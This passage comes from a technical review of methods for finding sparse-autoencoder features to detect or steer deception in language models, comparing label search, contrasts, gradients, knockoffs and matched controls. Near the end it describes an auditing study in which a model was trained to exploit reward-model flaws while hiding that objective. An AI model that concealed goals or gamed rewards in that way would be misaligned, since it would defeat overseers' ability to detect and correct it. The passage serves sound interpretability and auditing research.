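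Arad and colleagues also calculated an input score, the share of a feature's most activating tokens that are among the tokens it promotes. Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were mostly in early layers and high output scores in later ones. Most labels describe the texts that activate a feature, so a researcher who searches labels for features to steer a model with will tend to find ones that detect a concept rather than ones that produce it.

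When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of promoted tokens per steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Random feature sets of the same size gave no significant improvement. The test is partly circular, because it counts the same tokens that determine the output score. Their second test avoids this by using AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods in which a language model judges whether a text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions.

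| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as originally reported by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain from filtering as two- to threefold, which is true relative to AxBench's original figures. Relative to their own rerun, filtering improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Prompting the model was still about twice as effective. Filtering also removes concepts whose features are hard to steer, so part of the gain may come from the remaining concepts being easier. The filter only drops features from a fixed list, so the result doesn't compare features chosen by label with features chosen from data.

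The output score suits concepts tied to particular words, such as hair, but deception has no fixed set of tokens to promote. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses a more general measure, which adds up the changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It first ranks features by how much more often they are active on task prompts than on neutral prompts and keeps the top 300, then drops those that barely change the output. The measure works for any behaviour because it doesn't depend on which tokens change, but for the same reason a feature that makes the model write in French would pass as easily as one that makes it lie.

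A feature must also do more than change the output to be useful for steering. In one 9B model, 2.7% of the features tested at layer 20 failed to respond as required at any strength tried, compared with 46% at layer 36. Whether a steering experiment fails can therefore depend on the layer as well as the feature.

### Why a feature can predict a behaviour without causing it

Guo and colleagues tested how well the scores used to discover features predict the effects of changing those features. They had Gemma 2 9B complete the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that their discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though doing so changed the activations much less. They chose this example after seeing the results, but their wider tests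 show the same pattern.

Suppose that two features, A and B, always have the same activation in natural text, and only B affects the output. Whenever A rises by 1 in that text, so do B and the output, so a probe that uses only A predicts that raising A by 1 will raise the output by 1. But steering A leaves B unchanged, so the actual effect is zero. No amount of natural text can correct this mistake, because A and B always have the same activation there.

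The model's gradient provides the missing information. It measures how quickly the output changes as each number in the activations changes. If an intervention adds Δ to the activations and F is the output of interest, then

predicted effect = average of Δ · ∇F over the prompts

For steering, Δ is a multiple of the feature's direction dᵢ. One backward pass through the model gives ∇F for a prompt. Researchers can combine this gradient with the direction of every feature in that layer to estimate thousands of effects without running a steering experiment for each.

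Guo and colleagues tested this on four models, using tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. For features found by their main discovery method, the typical gradient estimate was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the size of the probe's coefficient. In small steering experiments, the gradient estimates closely matched the real effects. When switching a feature off (ablation) had any effect, they also predicted the direction of change correctly 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored low partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. It read only the last token, while many of the features were active earlier in the prompt.

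The estimates also helped to choose features. In 28 comparisons, the feature chosen by gradient had the largest steering effect 16 times, compared with three times for the original discovery score and once for the probe.

The gradient is reliable only for moderate changes. At five times a feature's maximum activation, most real effects differed from the predicted effect by more than half the predicted size. Anthropic demonstrated its secrecy feature at this strength, so a gradient might not have predicted that result. None of the tasks involves safety, and each has a known answer whose probability can serve as F. To study deception, a researcher would first have to choose a suitable output to serve as F, such as the difference between the scores of a true and a false answer.

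*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering. It suggests adding features whose directions are close to a probe's, since a dictionary may have split the concept across these features.

### What else a contrast can pick up

Deceptive texts also differ from honest ones in topic, style and vocabulary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such differences matter for features that supposedly represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, it takes the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d between texts that reason step by step and ordinary web text.

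They first tested whether a few words were enough to activate these features. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most, such as "wait" or "let", and inserted one or a few of them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became noticeably more active, including those with small effects. In the 14 combinations reported in most detail, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8).

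The remaining features needed a more elaborate test. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature responded to and then wrote two kinds of text to challenge the idea that this was reasoning:

- Ordinary text without reasoning that should activate the feature. This counted if the activation was more than half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning texts.
- A paraphrase of reasoning that had strongly activated the feature. This counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.

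Ma and colleagues tested 248 features, giving Gemini up to ten rounds for each, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

The test is demanding, and it would help to know whether a feature for an ordinary concept would pass. A coffee feature might also fail to activate on a paraphrase that avoids the word, or activate on a text about cafés. If hardly any feature could pass ten rounds, the result would reflect SAE features in general more than reasoning. The reasoning datasets were also loosely matched to the web text they were compared with. One of the two consists of difficult mathematics problems, which differ from web text in much more than whether they contain reasoning. Assogba and colleagues' method of comparing identical tokens would have excluded many of these features from the start.

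Ma and colleagues also explain why SAEs might favour such cues. They describe the activation during reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is a cue that appears in most reasoning texts, such as "wait", and g is everything else about the reasoning, which varies from text to text and is spread over many directions. The sparsity penalty reduces the strength of every direction by the same amount, λ/2, and removes any direction weaker than that.

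Suppose a = b = 1, g is spread over 100 directions, and λ = 0.4. The cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared strength. Each of the other directions has a typical strength of 0.1, which is below the cut of 0.2, so nearly all drop to zero. Together they keep only about 1% of their squared strength. The SAE therefore almost completely loses the part that varies, even though it was originally as strong as the cue.

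Deception seems to fit this simplified model, which is not based on an analysis of a trained SAE. Lies can be about anything, but the deceptive examples in a dataset often share words such as "secret" or "pretend". Contrasting them with non-deceptive examples would then find good features for those words and could easily miss features for deception.

Ma and colleagues also tried to improve Gemma 3's reasoning by amplifying the top three features at one layer, but they describe the changes as minimal or negative. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another. The features therefore influence the model, but amplifying them doesn't make it reason better.

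### Knockoffs

Knockoffs, which are artificial comparison features, are another way to limit false discoveries. Enkhbayar applied them to sentiment in film reviews, using Pythia 70M.

1. For each feature, generate a knockoff with the same average and the same correlations with the other features, but without using the reviews' ratings. It can't carry any information about sentiment that the real features lack.
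2. Train one classifier on the real features and the knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, calculate W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|.
4. Choose the lowest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most the acceptable share of false discoveries.

The last step works because a feature with no information of its own is equally likely to score above or below its knockoff. The number of features that score well below their knockoffs therefore estimates how many score well above theirs by chance. If 30 features score at least 0.2 above their knockoffs and 2 score at least 0.2 below, the estimated share of false discoveries is (1 + 2)/30 = 10%.

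Enkhbayar tested 512 features with a target error rate of 10% and kept 129. The guarantee depends on generating good knockoffs, and Enkhbayar generated them as if the activations followed a bell curve. SAE activations are zero most of the time, so the real error rate could be different. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other three quarters of the features are noise or spurious correlations, which doesn't follow, because a feature can also miss the threshold when its effect is small or when another feature carries the same information.

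The method could also miss deception features. The 512 features were the most active of 32,768, and this filter would probably have removed a feature for a rare behaviour. The numerator in step 4 is also always at least 1, so with a target of 10% the method selects either no features or at least ten. If a dictionary had only three relevant features, all of them excellent for deception, the method would probably select none.

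Knockoffs also don't filter out features for words that happen to be common in the deceptive texts, even if those features don't represent deception. Guo and colleagues point out that controlling selection errors doesn't test the effect of changing a feature.

### Matched random features

Random features can show whether an effect is specific to the chosen features, if they are similar to the chosen features in every respect except the concept. In a steering experiment, the random features should come from the same layer, be active about as often and as strongly on the test prompts, and change the activations by about the same amount. If the researcher steers three features at once, each comparison should also steer three random features.

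Matching the comparison features to the chosen ones would have helped in several of the cases above. The random feature in the Qwen study seems to have broken the model, and the comparison groups in Lim and colleagues' study of secrecy were active less often than the chosen features. Arad and colleagues matched the size of their random sets. This is enough to show that removing features at random doesn't improve the average, but not that their filter does better than choosing later layers. To check that, they repeated the test within later layers, and filtering still helped.

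As in Lim and colleagues' study, the number of comparisons limits how small a p-value can be. If a chosen feature has a larger effect than all n matched random features, its p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a researcher who tests 50 features with a Bonferroni correction needs at least 999 random ones. Using short answers or estimating effects with gradients would make this practical.

Comparing a feature with random features can't rule out that a related concept explains its effect. A feature for formal language might affect refusals more than any random feature, so researchers should also include features for the most closely related concepts. For deception, these could be features for fiction, secrecy and role-play.

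### When reading labels works well

A researcher who suspects that a model has a hidden problem, but doesn't know what kind, has no obvious pair of text sets to contrast. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues created this situation by training a model to exploit flaws in reward models while hiding this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, using methods that included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data.

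Labels are useful in such an audit because they let people notice things they weren't looking for. An auditor can run the model on ordinary requests, list the most active features and read their labels. A label about how reward models score answers would be surprising on a request for a recipe. The auditor could then search the training data or question the model, and would lose only a few minutes if the label turned out to be wrong.

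One good lead can be enough to solve an audit, even if most of the relevant features have poor labels. The auditor in this example also selects features by their activations and uses labels only to interpret them, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet. The teams' success is therefore weak evidence that searching labels for "deception" works. They also had other sources of information, so it isn't clear how much the labels contributed.

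### How the methods compare

None of these studies runs a label search and a contrast on the same model and the same lies, so the methods can't be ranked by measured error rate. The table compares the work each method typically requires and the errors it typically produces. Ma and colleagues' contrasts and word-insertion tests took about an hour per combination on one GPU, so collecting good examples usually takes more effort than running the tests.

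| Method | Cost | Typical false positives | Typical false negatives | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label search | Minutes, with no need to run the model | Features for texts about the concept, wrong labels | Features with wrong, vague or missing labels | These features have labels that match the query |
| Contrast | Two sets of examples and about an hour of computing | Features for topic, style or wording | Features for cases the examples don't cover, concepts split among many weak features | This feature separates these two sets of texts |
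| Probe on features | The same examples, plus training | The same as for a contrast | Features that duplicate others | These features together predict the behaviour on similar texts |
| Knockoffs | The same examples, plus a good statistical model of the activations | Features for wording that goes with the concept | Rare features, concepts with few features | Most of the selected features carry information about the distinction |
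| Effect on the output | One steered run per feature, or one backward pass per prompt | Features that change the output for unrelated reasons | Features that detect the concept but have little effect alone | Changing this feature changes this output |
| Contrast, then steering on new prompts with matched random features | Many more runs, plus a way to score the behaviour | Features for closely related concepts | Everything the contrast missed | This feature tracks and influences the behaviour in this setting |
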